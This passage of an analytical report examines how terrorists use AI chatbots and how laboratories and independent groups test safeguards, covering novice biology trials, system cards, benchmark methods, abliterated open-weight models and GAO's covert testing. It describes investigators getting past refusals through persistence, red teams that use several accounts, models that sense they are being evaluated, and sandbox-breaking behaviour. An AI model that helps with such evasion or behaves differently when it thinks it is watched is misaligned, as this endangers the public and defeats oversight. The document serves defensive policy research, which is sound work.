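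The two sides therefore disagree more about how much attention a moderate improvement deserves than about what AI does for terrorists. Juelich's interviews undermine the older view that jihadists adopt AI slowly and use it mainly for propaganda, but they are compatible with the scholars' main claim that AI has so far improved familiar kinds of attack without creating new ones.

### Novices and biological weapons

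The argument that conventional methods work well enough has little bearing on mass-casualty weapons, because attackers have mostly lacked the ability to use them. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using such weapons, though Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional. No terrorist case shows how much AI would help a novice with biology, so the evidence comes from trials with volunteers.

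In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either chatbots or the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

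The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it had too few successes to rule out a moderate one. A rough 95% interval for the chatbots' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the internet group's success rate. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically conclusive. On growing cells, 69% succeeded with chatbots and 55% without.

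Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit on computer-based problems. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had expert scores.

The two results can both be right, because they measure different abilities. A chatbot can supply most of the answer to a computer-based task, but producing living cells or a working sample in a laboratory also takes manual skill and the experience to notice when something looks wrong. Terrorism researchers make a similar distinction between explicit knowledge, which someone can write down, and tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing. Anthropic's small 2025 trial fits this pattern, since the benefit participants got from an unprotected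 model showed up in a written plan.

How much a chatbot helps a novice also depends on whether the novice lacks information or technique. Suppose success requires both adequate instructions and good technique, and nine in ten people in the internet group already have adequate instructions. If good technique is equally common among the rest, giving everyone perfect instructions would raise the group's success rate by only about a ninth. A chatbot can add more on problems chosen because a web search does not answer them, since far fewer people start with adequate information. Real weapon-making would probably involve both kinds of difficulty, as well as obtaining the materials, which Klein considers a major barrier.

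Both studies are also old, given how quickly AI models change. The laboratory trial took place in mid-2025, and the computer-based study appeared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user with biology. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the finding of no clear benefit may be out of date. A new trial would ideally be larger. It would also give the novices practice with the chatbot, because in the computer-based study the models working alone often did better than the people using them.

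### Which tool could have mattered

Most of the recorded plotters used public versions of popular chatbots. Vetting for Daybreak or Anthropic's cyber and life science programmes would not have stopped them, because they did not need a restricted model. Identity checks for every chatbot user would make it harder for banned users to return, but first-time attackers often have clean records and would pass.

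Bounties could have helped only if they had covered conventional attacks, but the current ones concentrate on biology and cybersecurity. Extending them would be difficult because many of a plotter's questions may be harmless on their own. A question about a building's opening hours needs no jailbreak, so a bounty hunter would have nothing to report. The combination of questions, or something the plotter has said about his intentions, reveals the plot.

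Red teams have more freedom to imitate the recorded cases. A team imitating Boko Haram would need several testers who share what works, use more than one account and return after each refusal. Juelich recommends testing against trained groups like this. A laboratory that tests only single users with single accounts could overestimate its protection against these groups.

| Type of case | Vetted access | Bounties and red teaming | Monitoring and referral |
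|---|---|---|---|
| Lone plotter on a public chatbot | Little effect | Could improve refusals if they covered conventional attacks | Probably the most useful, if the user shows his intentions |
| Organised group with trained users | Little effect on public models | Red teams could imitate groups that share methods and accounts | Could link accounts; arrests are harder in areas the group controls |
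| Attacker who uses only a device's camera | None | None | Little or none |
| Novice seeking a biological weapon | Keeps the less restricted models from the public | The main subject of current tests | Could notice repeated attempts |
| User of an open-weight model on his own computer | None after release | Could inform the decision to release | None by the developer |

Open-weight models could make the last row more important. On 26 May 2026 the Hugging Face platform hosted 368,944 text-generation models, according to CSIS. Many are small or variations on one another, so there are fewer capable models to choose from than the number suggests. Companies have a chance to notice plotters who use hosted chatbots, but a plotter who switches to an open-weight model leaves no conversation for a company to review.

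The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how that chance can be lost. An 18-year-old killed eight people there in February 2026. BEST TV's *Μελέτη* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned an account linked to the killer over concerns that it was being used in connection with violence. OpenAI did not inform the police, and said it had seen no sign of an imminent attack. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that the company's safety team had recommended contacting the police, and that the killer allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The family of a badly injured girl has sued OpenAI for failing to alert the police.

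According to these accounts, the monitoring alerted staff to the danger, and the failure was in deciding how to respond. A ban stops a person from using one account but doesn't change his intentions, and he can open another account or use a competitor's chatbot. It is uncertain whether reporting him to the police would have prevented the shooting. They might have found no legal basis to act, or might have intervened and then lost track of the case over the following eight months.

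A lower threshold for reports would also have drawbacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 of whom will carry out an attack within a year. If its reviewers report eight of them and one in every 100,000 harmless users, the police receive eight correct reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones. If the company reports only threats that look imminent, it might send two correct reports and 100 mistaken ones. The police would have far less to investigate, but six more attackers would go unreported, because a rule based on imminence can miss someone who plans for months.

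Meta told reporters that it had contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, according to tportal. That figure probably includes threats made on its social networks as well as to its chatbot, and Meta did not say how many proved serious. Companies could use data on which reports proved serious to set their thresholds for contacting police. They could also red-team the decision to report, by having testers play users whose conversations grow more threatening over several weeks and checking whether staff report them in time.

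## What the laboratories say they test for terrorism

A red team could imitate a lone plotter or a trained group, but outsiders can judge only the tests a laboratory describes publicly. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about terrorism and violent extremism (TVE) and finds that none of their safety frameworks treats TVE as a distinct risk.

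Heath knows the work first-hand because he consults as a red teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic. He could also gain from his advice to hold regular red-teaming exercises on terrorism, because his start-up, Syntony, turns red-team results into governance.

### Terrorism in the safety frameworks

Heath is right about the main point. The three companies' misuse thresholds concern particular weapons, cyberattacks or, at Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation. Each threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of who is using it.

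OpenAI's framework lists terror attacks as a possible result of the High biological and chemical capability, but doesn't require OpenAI to test how a terrorist group would use a model. Heath's claim that the framework mentions terrorists as distinct threat actors therefore needs qualifying.

The thresholds don't cover bombs, although Heath also writes "CBRNE", where the E stands for high-yield explosives. Even when Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the truck bomber Timothy McVeigh as an example, the threshold in question concerned CBRN weapons.

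All three companies forbid terrorist use in their usage policies. These policies give a company grounds to close an account, but they don't set a test that a model has to pass before release.

### What the system cards report

System cards give more detail about individual models. According to Heath, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category in its tests for disallowed content, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions extremism as a red-teaming scenario. He found no similar language in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in the cards he examined.

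An extremism score is hard to interpret if the company doesn't define extremism. Suppose a model refuses every request to praise a terrorist group, but only 40% of requests for help with planning an attack. On a test with 80 requests for praise and 20 for planning, it refuses 88 out of 100. With 20 for praise and 80 for planning, it refuses only 52. A company could truthfully call either figure its extremism score, so readers need to know what the prompts asked for and how many there were of each kind.

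Anthropic's later cards cover some related subjects. In its 1 September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, which a plotter posing as a security consultant could exploit.

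Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. The recorded uses of AI by terrorists are much closer to the subjects where it got worse. However, the card's summary gives no figures for the declines, so it doesn't show how serious they are.

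The results also depend on the product. On claude.ai, Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5 that these instructions made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without them. Someone planning an attack might therefore find weaker safeguards in another company's app that runs on the same model.

Fable's additional classifiers still cover only cyber tasks and biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They are of limited help against terrorism because someone planning a shooting, for example, would not need help with either. In such cases Anthropic has to rely on the model's own refusals, other classifiers and account monitoring.

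The same article reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This is a problem for any scripted test, because a tester who poses as an obvious would-be bomber may be refused help that the model would give in a more natural conversation.

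A laboratory can publish detailed results on a subject it treats as a major risk, such as biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes an exercise in which experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. For two scenarios, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. None of the reports on extremism described above has comparable figures for how much a model would help an attacker.

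### Locating people and guiding drones

Anthropic has published much more about conventional weapons since Heath's analysis came out in August. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes two sets of tests by the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies the most dangerous things Anthropic's models can do. One set is about finding people from scraps of information, and the other is about writing flight software for armed drones.

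For the first test, the team created social media posts about two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. Mythos Preview did best across the 200 tasks. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst around two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes.

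The team also asked models to work out where 6,000 photographs were taken. The table compares the models' results with those of the best human players of a similar game.

| Model or players | Median error | Photographs placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Top human players | 151 km | No figure |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
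| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The human figure is only a rough guide because the players saw street scenes, not personal photographs, and could move around in them.

In the last of these tests, models had to work out where each of 1,697 people lived from a week of their posts. The median error ranged from 20 to 31 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. For 135 people, at least one of six models guessed within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic thinks 23 of those were lucky guesses. Most of the remaining 112, or 6.6% of everyone tested, had mentioned something like a street or a named venue.

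These tasks resemble the work of an intelligence agency. They would matter to a terrorist looking for a particular politician or dissident, but not to one who wants to attack a crowd, because crowds are easy to find.

In the drone tests, each model wrote flight software for a simulated small drone and revised it using the results of a fixed number of launches. The best model, Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%. Across all nine settings, it hit its target on 20% of 540 launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys.

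Dropping a simulated payload was easier. When the target stood still, every model dropped the payload within five metres of it, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade, on at least 83% of flights. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 did so on 28% of flights and the other models on 7% or less. Most models could fly a route with a clean GPS signal, but when GPS was cut off on the final approach, even Opus 5 got within five metres on only about a third of its flights.

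Limiting access to models would do little to keep these drone skills from terrorists. Opus 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, did better overall on the drone tasks than the restricted Mythos models. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was much weaker at hitting vehicles but landed 83% of its payload flights close to a stationary target.

Anthropic built new classifiers against weapons development after it found people misusing Claude for such work. It expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the same engineering also has civilian uses. The drone scores measure what the models can do, not how often the classifiers would stop a user who asked for the same software.

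The tests also did not measure uplift, and Anthropic notes that attackers still need materials and equipment. Groups can already fly drones by hand, so automatic guidance would help them mainly where a pilot struggles. But the models worked alone without internet access, and a person working with them who could test real hardware would probably get further. At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. Juelich, in an article republished by Homeland Security News Wire, says the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, used Anthropic's coding tool to write guidance software for a rocket.

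### Coverage by tool

The next table shows how far each of the three tools covers six kinds of attack or support for attacks. "Not stated" means the published scopes of the programmes discussed so far do not mention the subject. The bounty column leaves out OpenAI's general Safety Bug Bounty.

| Subject | Limited access | Bounties | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attack | Less restricted Anthropic and OpenAI models for vetted life scientists | Biology only, at both companies | Anthropic's trials with volunteers and experts; AISI's tests of biological safeguards |
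| Radiological and nuclear attack | Not stated | Not stated in current terms | A year of tests on Claude by US nuclear security staff |
| Explosives and firearms | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic's simulated drone strikes and payload drops |
| Cyberattack on essential services | Anthropic's Specialized Access; OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Tests of cyber safeguards by AISI and the laboratories |
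| Target choice and planning | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic's tests on linking accounts and locating people, and its conversations about surveillance |
| Recruitment and propaganda | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's extremism category; Anthropic's extremism scenario and simulated influence campaigns |

A filled cell can still leave much untested. The drone tests are in the explosives row because the simulated drones attack targets, but the tests don't involve making a bomb or using a gun. The influence campaign test is not specifically about terrorism either. In it, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range for one of Anthropic's manipulation thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated.

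The limited-access column is mostly empty because the programmes give vetted users permission to do particular kinds of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Apart from some researchers and investigators, no obvious group of professionals needs a chatbot's help with recruiting extremists. The companies may refuse such help to everyone, so the empty cells don't mean that the public can get it freely.

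In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran bug bounty rounds that included chemical weapons, but the standing programmes they described in 2026 are narrower, and both are for biological jailbreaks. Chemical weapons matter for terrorism in particular, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The companies may test their chemical safeguards in other ways, but outsiders now have less reason to look for weaknesses in them.

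Specialists can turn secret knowledge into a usable safeguard, as the nuclear row shows. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Claude in a secure environment for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic use it to build defences. Counter-terrorism agencies could try the same for attack planning, though a conversation about planning an attack with a van is probably harder to recognise than one about a nuclear weapon.

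### Arrangements outside the laboratories

Nearly all the AI laboratories or their parent companies belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with more than 30 member platforms. For a policy brief on generative AI, GIFCT (2025) analysed 13 AI governance frameworks and held a discussion with 40 researchers, practitioners, company representatives and UN participants. Its working group on AI then set out good practice for products that extremists might exploit (GIFCT, 2025).

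GIFCT's best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. If one platform adds a propaganda video, the others can recognise copies of it. Heath points out that this works poorly for generative AI. A newly generated video has a new fingerprint, and a conversation in which someone plans an attack may produce no file to fingerprint at all. He wants a separate channel for sharing jailbreak patterns and signs of misuse, perhaps within GIFCT. (GIFCT's academic wing, GNET, published his article.)

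Terrorism features less in the rules that carry penalties. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act lists mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but not terrorism. This list affects what companies test. Anthropic, for example, brings in outside evaluators for its systemic risk areas under its compliance framework for the Code and similar laws. Adding terrorism to the list might therefore lead to more testing than another voluntary guide would. Of the bodies Heath reviewed, only the EU's AI Office can impose significant fines and compel developers to give it access to their models.

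AISI's published remit includes criminal misuse, which could easily cover a terrorist plot, but it does not name terrorism. The American institute, CAISI, has agreements to test laboratories' models before release. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, these agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and people only assume that terrorist misuse falls under one of them. *Guardrails Under Test* also presents a terrorism benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism. The organisation's director said in The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* that it built the benchmark because none existed.

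In the United States, a bill called the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would have the Director of National Intelligence's office send Congress a yearly report on terrorists' use of AI for six years. The Act, which was still a proposal in August 2026 (Heath, 2026), would not require laboratories to test anything. In March, a subcommittee chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office how extremists use AI and how federal agencies work with technology companies to stop them. The Accountability Office published test results on leading chatbots in November.

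### Whether terrorism should be a separate category

Supporters of a separate category argue that testing each means of attack on its own misses what an attacker does with several, even if no single answer is dangerous. Heath also notes that terrorism spans the existing categories, since a group may want help with propaganda, a cyberattack and a weapon. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) likewise argues that AI safety work should more closely reflect how extremists use AI in practice.

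A calculation shows how much a combination can reveal. Suppose one user in 10 million is planning an attack, and each of five questions is three times as likely to come from a plotter as from anyone else. If the questions are independent, the odds that someone who asks all five is a plotter are

$$\frac{3^5}{10{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{41{,}000}$$

After one question, the odds that the user is a plotter are about one in 3.3 million. If the user also writes something that a plotter is 1,000 times as likely to write, such as a threat against a named place, the odds rise to about one in 41, which is high enough for a person to review the conversation. A test that scores each answer separately cannot show whether a company's monitors would notice the difference.

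The same numbers also support the opposing view. Without the threat, about 41,000 harmless people fit the pattern for every plotter, possibly including novelists, journalists and event planners. A model that refused all of them would be too frustrating to use. Capability-based safeguards avoid this problem for the worst weapons because they don't depend on the user's motive. For those weapons, a separate terrorism test could largely repeat the biological test.

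Another objection is that conventional attacks would almost never meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if a terrorism category used it. The six completed attacks in ICCT's count killed 12 people in total. If the company lowered the threshold to a dozen deaths, a model might cross it by giving ordinary advice about vehicles or crowds. The company would then need its strictest safeguards for help that a search engine also provides. The modest improvement CSIS expects would justify attention but hardly a halt to development.

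A definition based on motive would also create political problems. Some governments call their peaceful opponents terrorists, and a laboratory using such a definition could endanger these opponents by reporting them to the police. Anthropic's people-finding tests illustrate the risk, since the fictional targets were protesters.

Most of these objections apply much more to a release threshold for terrorism than to regular tests. Heath mainly recommends exercises with outside experts, shared intelligence and permanent staff in government institutes. A laboratory could keep its existing thresholds and still publish a definition of terrorism, the number of scenarios it tested, and separate results for propaganda, planning and weapons. It could keep the prompts secret, as the bounties do.

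The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when a model does badly. If a bad result has no consequences, a company under pressure to release may ignore it. One possible rule would require the company to fix or publicly justify any decline from its previous model, so nobody would have to estimate how many deaths a given answer might cause. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it released Opus 5.5, which did worse than its predecessor in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The rule would also need a minimum standard, because otherwise a company whose last model helped in a third of the scenarios could keep releasing models that did the same.

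## Independent tests on terrorism scenarios

Enforcing a minimum standard would require a terrorism test that could be run on every laboratory's models. No test yet serves this purpose, but three groups outside the laboratories have run their own since late 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran its test with the broadcaster CNN. Tech Against Terrorism ran its benchmark twice, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested four chatbots. Earlier, in 2024, West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published *Generating Terror*, a study of how extremists might exploit the chatbots of that time.

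In all three groups' tests, popular products gave help with attacks. The rates the groups reported range from about 2% to 100% because they tested different things and graded the answers differently.

### Compliance, usable detail and uplift

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to rewire an old lamp. The chatbot complies if it answers instead of refusing. Its answer has usable detail if a reader could get the lamp working by following it. The chatbot provides uplift only if people using it repair more lamps than people using a search engine. A chatbot can comply but produce nonsense, or give correct instructions that provide no uplift because anyone could have found them in a minute.

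Testers can measure compliance with little effort by using another model to mark refusals in thousands of answers. They need people who know the subject to judge whether the detail is usable. None of the three groups compared people working with and without a chatbot, so none measured uplift in this sense, although Tech Against Terrorism uses the word.

### Ten chatbots and simulated teenagers

Between 5 November and 11 December 2025, CCDH and CNN ran hundreds of tests on the default free versions of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. The researchers posed as teenagers planning violence, then asked about targets and weapons, according to CCDH's summary in beSpacific's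 *Killer Apps*.

The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. ASIS International reports that only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If the researchers tested all ten chatbots equally often, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of their responses on average.

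The 75% figure is weak evidence of uplift because "actionable" answers included information anyone can find without AI, such as the campus map ChatGPT gave to a user interested in school violence. But it does show that most of the chatbots failed to connect an ordinary-looking question with what the user had already revealed. A software maintainer and a hospital intruder may word a request identically, but these simulated users had said enough for the chatbot to refuse and for the company to review their accounts.

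### One question at a time

Tech Against Terrorism published the first edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark on 1 July 2026. It asked 27 models almost 2,500 questions in total, about 90 per model, with no follow-up questions. It drew the questions from real terrorist use cases and compared each answer with what a web search would easily find. About a third of the answers offered more than such a search would.

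The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied what the user had asked for. A grader who read only the opening lines would have recorded 72% refusals. McElroy reports that full refusal rates varied by model, from almost 90% down to less than 50% for one leading product. Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 ranked safest, while two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom.

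The models also refused around 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of firearms. The chemical figure is the most surprising, since the laboratories' safety frameworks cover chemical weapons. But it is an average over models from many companies, so it doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT did badly.

Tech Against Terrorism calls these results a conservative floor, because it asked single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of its 151 use cases. That seems right for compliance, since a persistent user would probably get models to comply more often. The results aren't necessarily a floor for uplift, because an answer can contain more than a web search would find without making an attack more likely to succeed.

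The organisation itself funded the benchmark and offers to work with developers on their tests. Its director, Adam Hadley, is also chief executive of QuantSpark AI, according to the author note to *Guardrails Under Test* in the July 2026 issue of *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. He has some interest in persuading developers that they need outside help, but that is no reason to doubt the counts.

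### The October pass mark

The second edition came out on 9 October and was much larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models, ranked 134 of them, and used 627 questions that a terrorist would need answered to carry out an attack. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, the testers put more than 200 requests to each model in three rounds, varying the user's stated purpose. The total of 627 would be consistent with 209 requests, each asked three times.

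A model fails if it gives a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The score reflects how consistently the model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. A simple score of this kind would be

$$S=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

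where $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the model refuses that question and 0 if it answers. Suppose a test has four mild questions with a weight of 1 and one severe question with a weight of 6. A model that answers one mild question and refuses everything else scores 90. A model that answers only the severe question scores 40, although it also refuses four questions out of five. (The weights are invented.)

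Of the 134 ranked models, 81 failed and two, both Anthropic's, provisionally passed. The other 51 gave useful advice but did not fail outright, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 but did not pass.

The rule against even one complete answer suits the subject, because one may be all an attacker needs. But it also makes the result depend on how many questions there are. If a model gives a complete answer to a share $q$ of mass-casualty questions, and the answers are independent, its chance of getting through $n$ of them without a complete answer is

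$$(1-q)^n$$

With 200 such questions, a model that fails one question in 200 on average would pass them all 37% of the time, and one that fails one in 1,000 would do so 82% of the time. More models would fail a longer list, even if the models had not changed. Tech Against Terrorism could repeat the test several times to find out whether the two passes were partly due to luck.

LBC reports that 41 models gave at least four answers that terrorists could use without further information. Twenty-four gave a complete answer to a user who openly declared a terrorist purpose.

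Models usually refused when the user announced an attack. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) reports that an average of 1.9% of standard models' answers were usable in that case, compared with 16.9% when the user claimed a legitimate purpose. In the July edition, compliance also rose, from 17% to 42%, when only the stated purpose changed. Few real attackers would announce their intent, so the higher figures better indicate how often models would help them.

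The large apparent drop from July, when a third of answers gave usable help, to October is not good evidence of progress, because Tech Against Terrorism had changed the questions, the models and the grading. CBS News reports that the October benchmark also counts an answer against a model without checking whether anybody could use it. A weak model that gives a complete, specific but wrong answer would therefore still fail.

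Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies on 8 October, a day before the report came out. Meta told CBS News that Llama 3.1 undergoes safety evaluations and that its use policy prohibits harmful uses. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment, according to ENTER.CO.

### Copies with their safeguards removed

Thirteen of the models in the October test were copies of open-weight models altered to no longer refuse, a process called abliteration. All 13 failed. ČT24 reports that they answered between 87% and 92% of the questions on average. The altered Llama 3.1 8B scored about 3, compared with 97 for the original.

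In 2024 these copies took more than 24 days on average to appear after a new model's release, according to ENTER.CO, but they now take less than three. By late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. Many of those are probably duplicates or too small to help much, but the best altered copies will keep getting more capable as open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months.

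The evidence is mostly about availability rather than use. Tech Against Terrorism found no sign that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. LBC reports that a self-described Nazi built the chatbot from an altered model and charged for access.

Tech Against Terrorism wants hosting sites to hide from search results any altered copies of AI models that fail an independent test, and to verify the identity of anyone who downloads them. This would amount to a limited-access programme run by the host instead of the laboratory. It could make casual misuse harder, but only on sites that cooperate, and it would not affect copies people already have.

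### The GAO investigation

GAO's investigators kept trying after a refusal, whereas Tech Against Terrorism's testers in July moved on. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on 18 November 2026, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of that year. GAO tested two of the platforms on a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It assigned the scenarios at random and labelled the platforms A to D, so outsiders cannot tell which company's product produced which plan. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

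On every platform, the prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions. The investigators got past these safeguards each time and obtained an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO has not published the prompts. It discussed more than 300 of them with one of the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The company's representatives classed about a third of the replies as benign, a third as refusals, and others as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful.

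GAO judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, but did not predict whether the attack would succeed. Its investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and found them largely viable. According to FedScoop, the experts said the explosives would detonate and the attack on the grid would have an impact. The plans also had mistakes, such as a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. For safety, the investigators modified some of their checks and did not test every instruction.

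This is the best evidence of usable detail from any of the three groups, but it isn't clear how much of the detail came from the chatbots. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these sources. GAO replied that its methodology gave more information and that ChatGPT had eventually provided material someone could use in an attack. Both may be right, because a trained investigator can probably turn fragments into a workable plan where a novice could not.

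GAO also says the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms could turn it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It timed the planning with the platforms but not without them. Anthropic objected that without such a baseline the test could not show uplift. According to IBTimes UK, GAO agreed that a comparison with a control group would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure how much time the platforms save. For such a comparison, other investigators could work on the same scenarios for 12 hours with a search engine instead of the platforms, and experts could grade all the plans without knowing which group had written them.

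With one trial per platform, GAO agrees that the results do not support comparisons between companies. They do say something about the four together. If every platform had the same chance $p$ of producing a plan, four successes in four trials would happen at least 5% of the time only if

$$p^4\geq 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\geq 0.47$$

The result is therefore consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 50% to 100%. Each platform had only one trial, which succeeded, so the same method gives a lower bound of only 5% for any single platform.

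All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester who misrepresents a request can get harmful content, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

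OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not independently verify this. Rerunning old requests is also an easier test than the original, because an investigator refused by the newer model would have tried something else. Most of the 12 published defences that researchers examined in October 2025 had looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

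The companies are right that GAO's results describe models from the spring. Any audit that takes months to check and publish will have the same problem when companies release models this often. The results are therefore a poor guide to current products, but their age doesn't show that current products are safe.

### Why Claude can lead one test and fail another

Claude discouraged violence far more often than the average chatbot in the CCDH test, ranked among the safest models in July, and earned the only two passes in October. But it also gave GAO's investigators information for an attack.

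| Test | Products | Attempts | What counted against a product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | Free versions of ten chatbots | Hundreds of tests in 18 scenarios | Actionable help to a user planning violence | About 75% of responses |
| GAO, spring 2026 | Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | One extended attempt on each | Information that could help someone plan an attack | All four |
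| CT-AI, July 2026 | 27 models | Almost 2,500 single questions in all | More help than an easy web search | About a third of responses |
| CT-AI, October 2026 | 134 ranked models | 627 questions each | One complete mass-casualty answer, or a score below 90 | 81 failed, two passed |

Persistence is probably the main reason. In a test with single questions, a model passes if it refuses, and the tester moves on. GAO's investigators could use each refusal to decide what to try next. A model could refuse 99% of first attempts and still answer someone who keeps trying for a day.

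The same conversation can count as a success or a failure depending on how it is graded. According to FedScoop, OpenAI judged that three of ChatGPT's responses to GAO fell short of its policies. If those were among the 325 it reviewed, the share was below 1%, an excellent result as an average. GAO counted the whole exercise as a failure because its investigators got what they wanted. Averages are useful for comparing models, but GAO's method is closer to how an attacker would judge the result.

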